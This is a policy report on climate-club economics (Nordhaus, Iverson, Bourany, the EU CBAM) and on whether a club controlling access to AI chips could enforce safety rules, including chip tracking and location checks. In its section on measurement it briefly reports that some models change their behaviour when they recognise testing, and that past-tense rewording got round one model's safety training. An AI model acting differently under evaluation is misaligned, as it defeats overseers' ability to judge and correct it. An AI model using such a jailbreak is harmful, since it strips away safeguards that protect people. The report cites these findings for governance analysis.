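To find the matching carbon price, divide the cost of a slightly larger cut, 2αμᵢθᵢQ, by the number of tonnes it removes, σθᵢQ. The result is a cost per tonne of 2αμᵢ/σ. Substituting the value of μᵢ above gives the price the country will choose:

τᵢ = θᵢγ

A country acting alone therefore sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global social cost of carbon. If a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, a country with 15% of world output will charge its polluters $15. The efficient price is the full $100, which a government that cared equally about everyone would choose.

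The average price in a world of such countries depends on how concentrated the world economy is. With ten equal countries, each sets 10% of the efficient price, so the average is also 10%. For unequal countries, Nordhaus weights each price by the country's size, which amounts to summing the squared output shares. Real GDP figures give about 12%. He notes that a more detailed model with twelve regions produced 11%, which is close to the simpler estimate.

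### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Countries can do better by acting together. A coalition that maximises its members' joint welfare counts the damage to all of them, so it sets a carbon price equal to their combined share of world output times γ. If every country joined, this price would be efficient. But the larger the coalition, the stronger the incentive to leave, as the example of ten equal countries shows.

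In this model, each of ten countries spends one unit on emission cuts when it acts alone, and those cuts are worth two units to every country, including itself. If all ten act alone, each gets 20 units of benefit at a cost of one, for a net 19. If all ten cooperate, each cuts ten times as much, which costs it 100 units and brings it 200, for a net 100. If one country then leaves, the other nine count only the damage to themselves, and each cuts nine times as much as it would alone. The country that left still gets 162 units from their cuts, plus a net one from its own, for a total of 163. Each country would therefore gain by leaving while the others cooperate, even though all ten are far better off under full cooperation than under none.

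The same calculation works for a coalition of any size. The figures below leave out the benefit from countries outside the coalition, which is the same whether a member stays or leaves.

| Members | Net benefit of staying | Net benefit of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 163 |

Only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, regardless of how many countries there are or how bad climate change is. Nordhaus assumes that a tie between the two sizes goes to the smaller one, so the ten countries form five pairs. Each pair considers only the damage to its own two members and sets a carbon price at one fifth of the efficient level, which is twice what each country would set alone but still much too low.

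He calls this the small-coalition paradox. Models with more realistic countries mostly reproduce it: without penalties, stable coalitions are either small or shallow, meaning members promise little more than they would have done anyway. He also cites the economist Scott Barrett, whose review of existing environmental treaties found very few that made countries spend much more on a global public good than they would have spent alone. The treaties that succeeded had penalties from outside the environmental problem itself.

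### What an outside penalty changes

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, so in principle they could punish a free-rider by cutting their own emissions less. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty because it uses only the choices already in the climate game. It works badly with many countries because the extra emissions harm the punishers as well as the country that left, and few governments would wreck an agreement because one small member had quit.

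An external penalty comes from a relationship other than the one the agreement covers. In his example, the parties to a whaling treaty put duties on an uncooperative country's exports. The duties don't protect whales directly, but they reduce what the country gains by refusing to cooperate. Trade is useful for this because countries value it highly and an importer can aim a tariff at one exporter. A small tariff may even benefit the country that imposes it. If that country is a large market, foreign sellers have to lower their prices to keep selling there, so they bear part of the tax. By contrast, most sanctions hurt both sides, which makes threats to use them less believable.

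Nordhaus proposes that members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The more familiar carbon duty taxes each import according to the emissions from making it. Nordhaus thinks carbon duties would attract few members because most emissions come from things that countries don't trade. Coal power stations, for example, are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. He accepts that a uniform tariff would conflict with current trade law, and wants governments to amend that law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation.

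His example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries shows the effect most clearly. The carbon price is $25 a tonne, and the amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on trade | +36.7 | −15.6 |
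| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

For the United States, joining is worth $8.2 billion a year less than staying out if the club has no tariff, and $44.1 billion more if it does. Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion the United States gains by taxing the remaining outsiders. That gain shrinks as more countries join and disappears once everyone is in. A club that includes every country can rely only on what a member would lose by leaving.

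### How many countries join

Nordhaus built C-DICE, a version of his climate-economy model DICE, to estimate which countries would form a coalition. It divides the world into 15 regions, which are either single countries or groups such as the European Union. Output, emissions and trade flows come from data for about 2011, and each region has its own costs for cutting emissions. The model covers a single period, in which each region considers only its own income inside and outside the club.

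He tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. In each, he set the carbon price equal to the assumed global social cost of carbon, so versions with a higher price also assume more climate damage. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 coalitions. His program starts with one of them, picks a random set of regions and switches each from member to outsider or the reverse. If all the regions that switched are better off, the new coalition replaces the old one. The program repeats this until it finds no group of regions that would all gain by switching. This test is stricter than checking whether any single country wants to leave, because it also allows several to leave or join together.

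At a zero tariff, no region joins at any price. The other results depend heavily on the price:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if all join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Nine regions at 1%; all 15 at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About three at 2%, in shifting coalitions; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four at 9%, in shifting coalitions; not all 15 even at 10% |

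When the club demands a carbon price of $50, a 5% tariff is enough to obtain more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club mostly fails. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world is lower when the club demands $100 than when it demands $50, because so many regions prefer to pay the tariff. A club with few members also imposes a weak penalty, since outsiders face the tariff in only a few markets.

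The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises steeply with the price, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. A large country might bear 10% of the world's climate damage. If global damage is $25 per ton of CO2, joining means raising its carbon price from $2.50 to $25. If global damage is $100, the rise is from $10 to $100. In the simple model above, this fourfold increase makes the net cost of joining sixteen times as large. So a modest penalty can support modest obligations, but the penalty has to grow quickly as the obligations become more demanding.

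Regions are more likely to join if they trade a lot, suffer more from climate change and can cut emissions cheaply. Across the versions with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time, the European Union 83%, the United States 70%, China 63%, India 53% and South Africa 45%. South Africa and the Eurasian group were fairly often worse off than they would have been with no club, because their economies emit a lot relative to what they produce and they had to choose between expensive cuts and expensive tariffs.

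Nordhaus also ran the model starting with the members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions targets for richer countries but had no penalty for staying out. The coalition collapsed completely in every run. This matches what happened, although the model leaves out domestic politics, which also mattered when the United States refused to ratify.

Nordhaus rules out payments between members, though the poorest countries would not have to meet the full obligations. He does so because of what he calls the stab-in-the-back problem. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. A single carbon price leaves less to bargain over, but without payments the club can't compensate countries that lose by joining.

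The results also depend on outsiders accepting the tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus presents the study as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. He warns that linking climate policy to trade endangers an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

### Can a few countries start one?

C-DICE finds coalitions that would last, but it doesn't model how a club grows from a few founders. Later researchers studied this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which each country follows simple rules and reacts to what the others do. The model has 141 actors, with the EU counted as one. Members must spend at least 1% of GDP on cutting emissions. "Enthusiastic" countries start the club without waiting for others, but leave if membership makes them worse off than having no club. A "reluctant" country joins only if its own benefits are greater than the 1% fee.

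The founders can offer better access to their markets to members only. They can also promise to cut emissions further if another country joins. The value of market access grows with the size of the members' combined economy, so each new member makes the club more attractive to the next. At the lowest nonzero value the simulations used for this benefit, a club of the United States and the EU would raise each one's GDP by about 0.3%, roughly what economists expected from a transatlantic trade deal.

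Without market access or conditional promises, the founders had no way to attract other states, and only three of the clubs survived. At the realistic level of market access, every club survived except one started by China alone, and China joined all the others. At twice that level, the EU on its own attracted China, India and Indonesia. Nearly all the clubs became universal at two and a half times the realistic level, but the researchers call that very optimistic.

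Promises to do more achieved little on their own but a lot when combined with market access. At the doubled level, the combination produced clubs covering about 80% of world emissions, whoever started them. A group of the 30 countries most vulnerable to climate change could recruit only China when it relied on market access alone, because its members' economies are so small.

The model probably makes starting a club look easier than it is, because in it members always keep their promises and factories never move to countries with looser rules. The main runs also leave out foreign policy. In runs that included military disputes, some agreements between large emitters failed, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India.

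Another way to start small is to ask less of outsiders. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) proposes a first tier of a few large economies that set their own carbon price. All other countries form a second tier and must charge a fixed fraction of that price, called the match rate, or face tariffs. The match rate also encourages the leaders to set a higher price themselves, much as matched donations encourage people to give to charity. If countries differ only in size, leaders with 20% of the world economy would normally set 20% of the efficient price. With a match rate of 40%, every dollar they add to their own price also adds 40 cents in the other 80% of the world economy, and their preferred price rises to 52% of the efficient level.

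Matching also makes the cuts much cheaper. Iverson calculates that if the United States and the EU, with 22% of world emissions, made all the cuts themselves, a given reduction would cost the world 11.3 times as much as if every country did its share, because they would make very difficult cuts at home while easy ones elsewhere were not made. A match rate of only 10% reduces the multiple to 2.5.

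In Iverson's full model, the United States and the EU form a stable first tier. They set a carbon price at 60% of the global social cost of carbon and require others to match 42% of it. The world then makes about a third of the efficient emission cuts, compared with 7% if everyone acts alone and 9% if the same two run an ordinary club that nobody else joins. These figures are from December 2024, when Iverson corrected an error in his GDP measurement that had made the results look better.

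The EU could also form a stable first tier with Britain or Australia, although that group would achieve much less. The United States would be slightly better off, by $3.6 billion a year, if Britain took its place in the first tier, but the world would lose about $320 billion. China does best in the second tier, where it gains almost $70 billion a year, and would lose $10 billion if it joined the first tier. So even in a model designed around small groups, the largest economies have some reason to let someone else lead.

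The match rate is the weakest part of the argument. Iverson assumes that other countries will start a trade war if the leaders demand a match rate above their share of world GDP, but he admits that nobody knows the true limit. The tariffs needed are under 1% for Canada and Britain, which trade heavily with the leaders, and closer to 5% for Australia and Brazil. Holding the United States to its first-tier promise would take an EU tariff of more than 7%. If the EU and the United States don't threaten each other, the world achieves only 16% of the efficient cuts.

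Adding China to the core could achieve more. Iverson cites a trade model by Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour in which a club led by the United States, the EU and China achieves 68% of the efficient emissions cuts. The model covers only clubs that every country ends up joining, so it can't show what happens when some refuse.

### How strong does the penalty have to be?

Nordhaus picked the carbon prices and tariffs in advance. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, instead looks for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that maximizes world welfare, given that countries can leave. His model includes markets for oil, gas and coal, so it captures how a carbon tax affects countries that depend on selling them.

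The best club has a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on goods from outsiders. It includes every country except Russia, some other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If no country could free-ride, the best tax would be $130. But several developing countries in South Asia, Africa and the Middle East would refuse that tax however large the tariff, so the club sets the lower one to keep them in.

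A tariff of 50% is far above the 2% to 5% that Nordhaus found sufficient. Part of the difference is that the carbon tax is more than twice the $50 at which his club still works well. Bourany also models trade in more detail, and in that model the worst the club can do to a country is end its trade with members, so a country that gains little from that trade loses little. Russia and the Gulf states sell oil and gas, which the basic version of the club doesn't tax, and trade relatively little else. When Bourany lets the club put tariffs on fossil fuels too, they join, and the club reaches the efficient outcome with every country in it. Penalties that look equally harsh can therefore have very different effects, depending on what the outsider sells and to whom.

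Carbon duties do poorly in this model as well. Making a dollar's worth of traded goods releases only about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a duty based on the club's carbon price of $110 a tonne would add about 3% to the price of an average import. To replace the 50% tariff, the club would have to charge $1,250 a tonne at the border, more than ten times what its own companies pay.

Bourany also models outsiders retaliating together. Joint retaliation makes leaving more attractive when the club combines a high carbon tax with a moderate tariff. But a trade war hurts outsiders too, and if the club is large enough, the threat of one can bring every country in. Retaliation is therefore most dangerous to a club while it is small.

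### Climate clubs in practice

Governments have formed many climate groups, but almost none has penalized countries for staying out. In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, 36 countries that together produced less than a fifth of world emissions completed binding commitments. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every state, but each sets its own target and faces no sanction for missing it. One review of 17 smaller climate clubs found that they were little more than forums for political dialogue.

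The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. It restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member has joined. States joined partly because of these restrictions, but also because companies developed substitutes at a reasonable cost and richer members paid poorer ones to switch.

The G7 countries agreed in 2022 to found an organisation called the Climate Club. Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, had promoted the idea, and the club opened fully in December 2023 with 36 members and Germany and Chile as its chairs. Members discuss standards for low-emission steel and cement and help developing countries find support for cleaner industry. They don't have to adopt a minimum carbon price, and the club imposes no tariff on outsiders. In the models above, a club like this would change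 almost nothing, because a country loses so little by staying out.

The existing policy closest to a border penalty is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which took full effect on 1 January 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion*, it covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen, and aims to make imports bear the same carbon costs as goods made in the EU. Importers can declare measured emissions or use EU default values, and can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The deduction gives that country's government a reason to collect the money itself.

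The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is a carbon duty, the type of penalty that Nordhaus and Bourany expect to recruit few countries. Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the EU created it mainly to replace the free emission permits that had protected its industries from competitors with lower carbon costs. It may also have encouraged carbon pricing elsewhere. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to set up its own. Both had domestic reasons too, so it is hard to say how much the CBAM contributed.

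On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to extend the charge to 417 more products from 2028, including machinery, car parts and household appliances. Yicai Global reports that this would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion. The extension is meant to stop companies from avoiding the charge on steel by turning the steel into a simple product before shipping it.

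Other governments object to the charge even in its present form. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) describes growing opposition around the world before November's UN climate conference. India has raised the charge in trade negotiations, and an official quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address CBAM Hurdles, Says Official* (2026) expects the agreement with the EU to address it. In response to the expansion, China's commerce ministry asked companies whether the charge breaks trade rules and what China should do about it. The ministry had taken no countermeasures by 2 December, and the consultation runs until the end of the month.

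## Does the climate-club argument hold for AI chips?

The climate-club argument holds in part for AI chips. The threat of losing access to advanced chips could persuade many importing countries to accept safety rules. It would probably have much less effect on a rival power that builds its own frontier AI, and whose developers create more of the risk. A chip club would also differ from a climate club in what it protects and how it punishes outsiders, and it would have more trouble measuring results.

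| | Climate club | Chip club |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefit | A more stable climate | Fewer catastrophic AI accidents and less misuse |
| What a free-rider does | Burns cheap fuel while others pay to cut emissions | Skips safety work while others pay for it, and may overtake them |
| Penalty for outsiders | A tariff on their exports | No new advanced AI chips |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly outsiders; a large importer may even gain | Outsiders, and the suppliers that lose sales |
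| Effect if the outsider never joins | Its emissions hardly change | It has less computing power for dangerous projects |
| How members shut outsiders out | Customs officers tax goods by origin | A few suppliers refuse to sell, but buyers may smuggle, rent or make chips |
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | None that captures safety |

### Safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) explains why nobody has enough reason to pay for safety. A company that tests its models carefully bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others. Governments have a similar reason to leave the expense to one another. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, even a country that had regulated its own developers well would be at risk.

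The methods that make AI safer are easier to keep from others, since a company can patent them or keep them secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors gain from sharing some of this work, such as ways to evaluate risks and verify agreements. But some safety research also makes models more capable, a difficulty that Blomquist and colleagues discuss at length. Rivals can share a procedure for responding to accidents without much worry, but sharing a better way to see how a model works inside may help someone build a stronger one. Governments could do the safer kind of sharing in the outer layer, without threatening to withhold chips. They need that threat for obligations that require sacrifice, above all restraining their own developers.

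Public goods also differ in how contributions add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a climate club that covers most of the world's emissions can make most of the necessary cuts. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that parts of AI safety depend on the weakest link instead, because an unsafe system built anywhere could harm everyone. A chip club with a hundred members might therefore achieve little if it left out one country that could build such a system.

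In Nordhaus's simple model, the coalitions that last without a penalty have two or three countries. That is far too few to protect the climate, but two countries might be enough to cover most frontier AI, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. This is a point in favour of a treaty led by Washington and Beijing.

The number of companies is small too, and Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes deals between AI developers, argues that violations are easier to observe when there are few labs. Each deal would still take money and effort to negotiate and verify.

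Sometimes one country has enough at stake to provide a public good by itself. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) notes that a dominant power can choose the arrangement closest to its wishes and still leave everyone better off, as long as the others prefer joining to staying out. The United States could start a chip club this way. However, Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting alone may speed up the race between them.

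### Free-riding and racing

A country that free-rides on a climate club saves money but doesn't usually gain military power. A country that stays out of an AI agreement may gain a lead over the members, whose safety rules slow them down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore distinguishes free-riding on others' safety spending from racing, in which competition pushes developers to cut corners.

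*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the race as a formula:

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

In the formula, Uᵢ is a country's security, mᵢ is its AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is the weight it gives to the rival's capability. Suppose ψ is 1 and both countries start at a capability of 10, so each has a security score of 0. If one pauses to work on safety while the other advances to 12, the first drops to −2 and the second rises to 2. Both therefore do as little safety work as they can. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for the damage an AI disaster would do to the country itself.

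That damage could be enormous, and it gives governments a selfish reason for caution. The reason is weaker in climate policy, where most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on others. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the danger in a model of two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Each state can pause, or it can race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers. The model has four possible outcomes:

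- Both states pause because they fear a catastrophe so much that racing isn't worth it. They would do this without any club.
- Both race because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither trusts the other to pause. Here inspections might help more than penalties.
- The leader pauses, and the state behind it races to catch up.

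Cutting off a rival's chips would widen the gap between the two states. In this model, a wider gap makes it less likely that both states will race, but it may leave the weaker state racing alone. Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a pause now but expect more as people take the danger more seriously. Two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

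*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a risk of losing control of 10% or more if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) scores transformative AI as harder to govern than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs, though the scores are rough judgements in a preliminary paper.

The incentive to cheat also depends on how quickly members can detect cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in controls, sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the value of winning a race. If the other side notices quickly, the state that breaks the agreement first has only about a 50% chance of winning. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and both catastrophe and losing are worth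 nothing, cheating is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2, times as much as the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 80%, victory needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much.

### Refusing chips as a penalty

A chip club's biggest advantage over a climate club is that it can slow down even countries that never join. A tariff helps the climate mainly by persuading outsiders to join, but refusing to sell chips also leaves them with less computing power for training and running dangerous systems.

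The same advantage makes the club's offer harder to believe. Members of a climate club want outsiders to join because every new member cuts emissions, but members of a chip club may benefit from keeping a rival weak. The rival therefore has reason to doubt that they would sell it chips even if it followed every rule. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a dominant power can gain by committing to limit its own coercion, because other countries then put less effort into escaping its influence. A chip club could make a similar commitment by publishing its entry conditions and letting an independent agency decide who has met them, as Belfield proposes.

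Nordhaus's conditions for a club include being able to exclude outsiders at fairly low cost. Having few suppliers makes exclusion easier in practice. Belfield compares chips with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. But refusing a sale loses revenue, whereas a tariff raises it.

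Small gaps in the club's control can also greatly weaken its power to coerce. Clayton and colleagues find that this power rises disproportionately as a group approaches complete control of an input. If the club's share of world chip production fell from 95% to 85%, the supply available elsewhere would triple, from 5% to 15%. That might be enough for a medium-sized country to manage without the club.

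### Which countries would join?

A country gives in to a threat of this kind only if complying leaves it no worse off than refusing. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) call this limit the participation constraint in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. One of their examples is ASML's lithography machines. Withholding them gives the supplier power over China only while China can't buy or make a close substitute.

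A simple model shows what this means for a chip club. The numbers are only illustrative. Let v be the value to a country of full access to the club's chips, c the cost of following the club's rules, and s the share of v that the country could obtain without the club, through its own chips, smuggling or more efficient software. A member gets v − c and an outsider gets sv, so a country joins if:

v − c ≥ sv, or s ≤ 1 − c/v

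| | Small importer | Rival power |
|---|---|---|
| Value of access (v) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the rules (c) | 20 | 70 |
| Value of joining (v − c) | 80 | 30 |
| Highest s at which it joins | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The small importer mostly runs models trained by other countries, so it loses little by following the safety rules. The rival might lose the same 20 to testing and inspections, plus 50 by giving up its chance to lead in AI. If both can replace half the value of the club's chips, each gets 50 by staying out. The importer joins because membership is worth 80 to it, while the rival stays out because membership is worth only 30. If the rival valued its chance to lead so highly that c was more than 100, it would refuse to join even if it had no substitutes.

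A rival power is also likely to have a higher s, because it has more money and engineers to build a chip industry. Even if both countries start at 0.2 and add 0.05 a year, the rival reaches its limit after two years and the importer after twelve.

The threat itself can raise s. Clayton and colleagues show that when companies expect a foreign power to cut off supplies, they produce more at home beforehand. Promised rewards have a weaker effect, because they don't leave a state that refuses any worse off. This supports O'Keefe's plan to combine export controls with benefit-sharing. If members also received benefits worth 20 that outsiders couldn't get, the rival's limit would rise from 0.3 to 0.5.

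Members could also drop the club's most restrictive rules. If that lowered c from 70 to 40, the rival would stay until s passed 0.6. Nordhaus's simulations showed the same pattern with lower carbon prices. But the dropped rules may be the ones that would have prevented an accident.

The cost c should be net of whatever a country gains from making its own AI safer. A government that greatly fears an AI disaster may have a negative c and would then follow the rules without any threat. The model also treats each country separately, but if a rival stayed out, some members might decide it was too risky to restrain their own developers.

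In this model, the club recruits importers much more easily than the powers that matter most for frontier risk. Having importers as members would still be useful, since it would stop them from becoming the compute havens Belfield describes. But a rival with its own chips and developers could keep developing AI without following any of the club's rules, though probably more slowly.

### What the club could measure

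A climate club can set one carbon price and check whether each member charges it, but AI safety has no equivalent measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current tests don't reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave. For example, researchers got around one model's safety training by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense. AAP's press release on the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that some models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

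Computing power is much easier to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a regulator can estimate it before training begins and that outsiders can verify it. More training compute generally means a more capable model, but the measure would become less useful if that stopped being true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

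A club could check whether a developer had reported a large training run and carried out the required tests. It would have more trouble checking whether the model was safe. A government could keep its access to chips by making its companies follow these procedures, even if the tests missed a danger.

### Tradable compute permits

Some researchers would borrow a different idea from climate policy: emissions trading, in which a regulator limits total pollution and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes similar permits for high-stakes training runs. He notes that emissions covered by the EU's trading system have fallen by about 47%, although it issued too many permits at first and their price crashed.

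Under his plan, a regulator would cap the total computing power for these runs, and independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. Suppose two companies each want to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. A company with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need almost twice as many. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating. Permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries, which would give those countries a reason to support the system.

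Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to avoid the rules. His multiplier also depends on the kind of safety evaluations that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds unreliable. Trading is a further problem because a rich company with poor safeguards could buy more permits. A tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it, but it could matter a great deal which company trains a model.

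Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply trading to running models instead of training them, because they think a cap on all development would be unrealistic and would hurt research. They want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. In their model, a company uses x units of computation to improve its results, at a cost of a per unit, and chooses the x that maximises:

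−x⁻ᵏ − ax

The constant k describes how quickly extra computation improves the results. The company's best amount of computation is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Trading adds a price b to each unit, because the company must either buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one, so the best amount falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its computation from 10 units to about 7.

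That calculation takes the company's allowance as fixed. Under Bornstein and Bedi's proposed allocation rule, a company that does more computing receives more allowances, so the total could keep growing unless regulators tightened the efficiency standard fast enough. Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries without the system.

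Free allowances may keep companies from leaving, but they don't give a reluctant government much reason to adopt the system. Permits divide a limit among developers whom a regulator already controls. A chip club could use permits for its own members, but it would still need the threat of losing chips, or some other penalty, to extend the limit to anyone else.

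## How could access to chips be made conditional, and compliance checked?

A threat to withhold chips works only if suppliers can tell which buyers are breaking the rules. A club would have to decide who qualifies, track chips after delivery and check what buyers do with them. Governments already know how to do most of the administrative work. Proving what a chip has been computing is much harder, and most of the technology for it is unfinished.

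### Before the chips leave

Suppose the club receives an order for 10,000 advanced chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. In Belfield's plan, an international agency would first determine whether Malaysia qualifies for the club's chips by examining its safety rules and how it enforces them. Certification can establish that a country has suitable laws and a regulator to apply them, but not that every company follows those laws. The agency would also have to repeat the review, because a new government could repeal the laws.

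The exporter would then apply for a licence. Officials would check who is buying, who owns the buyer, how many chips it wants and why. They could refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to admit inspectors. But a licence mostly records the buyer's promises. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after the first export. The agency has few resources to find out, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

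### Registry and chain of custody

The club would next need a registry of uniquely identified chips, like the one in Belfield's first phase, that also recorded where each chip was meant to be. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make them, but the millions already in use are harder because nobody has tracked them centrally.

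A serial number printed on a casing is weak evidence of which chip is inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a possible improvement, which is to identify each chip by tiny variations left by manufacturing. Researchers still have to establish how secure this method is.

The registry would also support a chain of custody, in which both sides record each handover as chips move from the factory to the server maker, the distributor and the data centre. If 10,000 chips leave the factory and 9,600 arrive, officials could tell from the records who last had the other 400, but not where they are now. Someone would also have to check the records against the actual chips. According to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some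 shipments. These can expose a smuggling route, but they cover only shipments officials already suspect.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends making a single organisation responsible for tracking where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there, however often the chip changes hands. Belfield's plan would penalise the last recorded owner of a missing chip but doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing the loss.

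### Checking location by signal delay

Once the chips are running, the club could check their location remotely. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

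maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. Even at the speed of light, the signal could have travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 600 km, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

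If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km. It could even be in Kuala Lumpur, with a busy network delaying the reply. The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but it can't show by itself that the chip has moved away, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A regulator could therefore tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but might not be able to tell whether it is in Singapore or the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait.

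*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that signal-delay checks are less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It concludes that a software version would be feasible and fairly cheap. According to Ansari, the institute's researchers estimate that setting up and maintaining several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million over several years. But CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It still prefers signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, to video or mail-in inspections.

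Scher and Thiergart think secure location checks on the chip are at least two years away. They set a higher standard because they assume the cheater is a leading military power that physically holds the chips and has billions of dollars to spend. The method depends on how well a chip protects its secret key, and they doubt that existing chips do this well enough. A separate secure module, which technicians could add to chips already in use, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. For the club, software checks might therefore be good enough for ordinary importers long before they were good enough for an agreement with a rival power.

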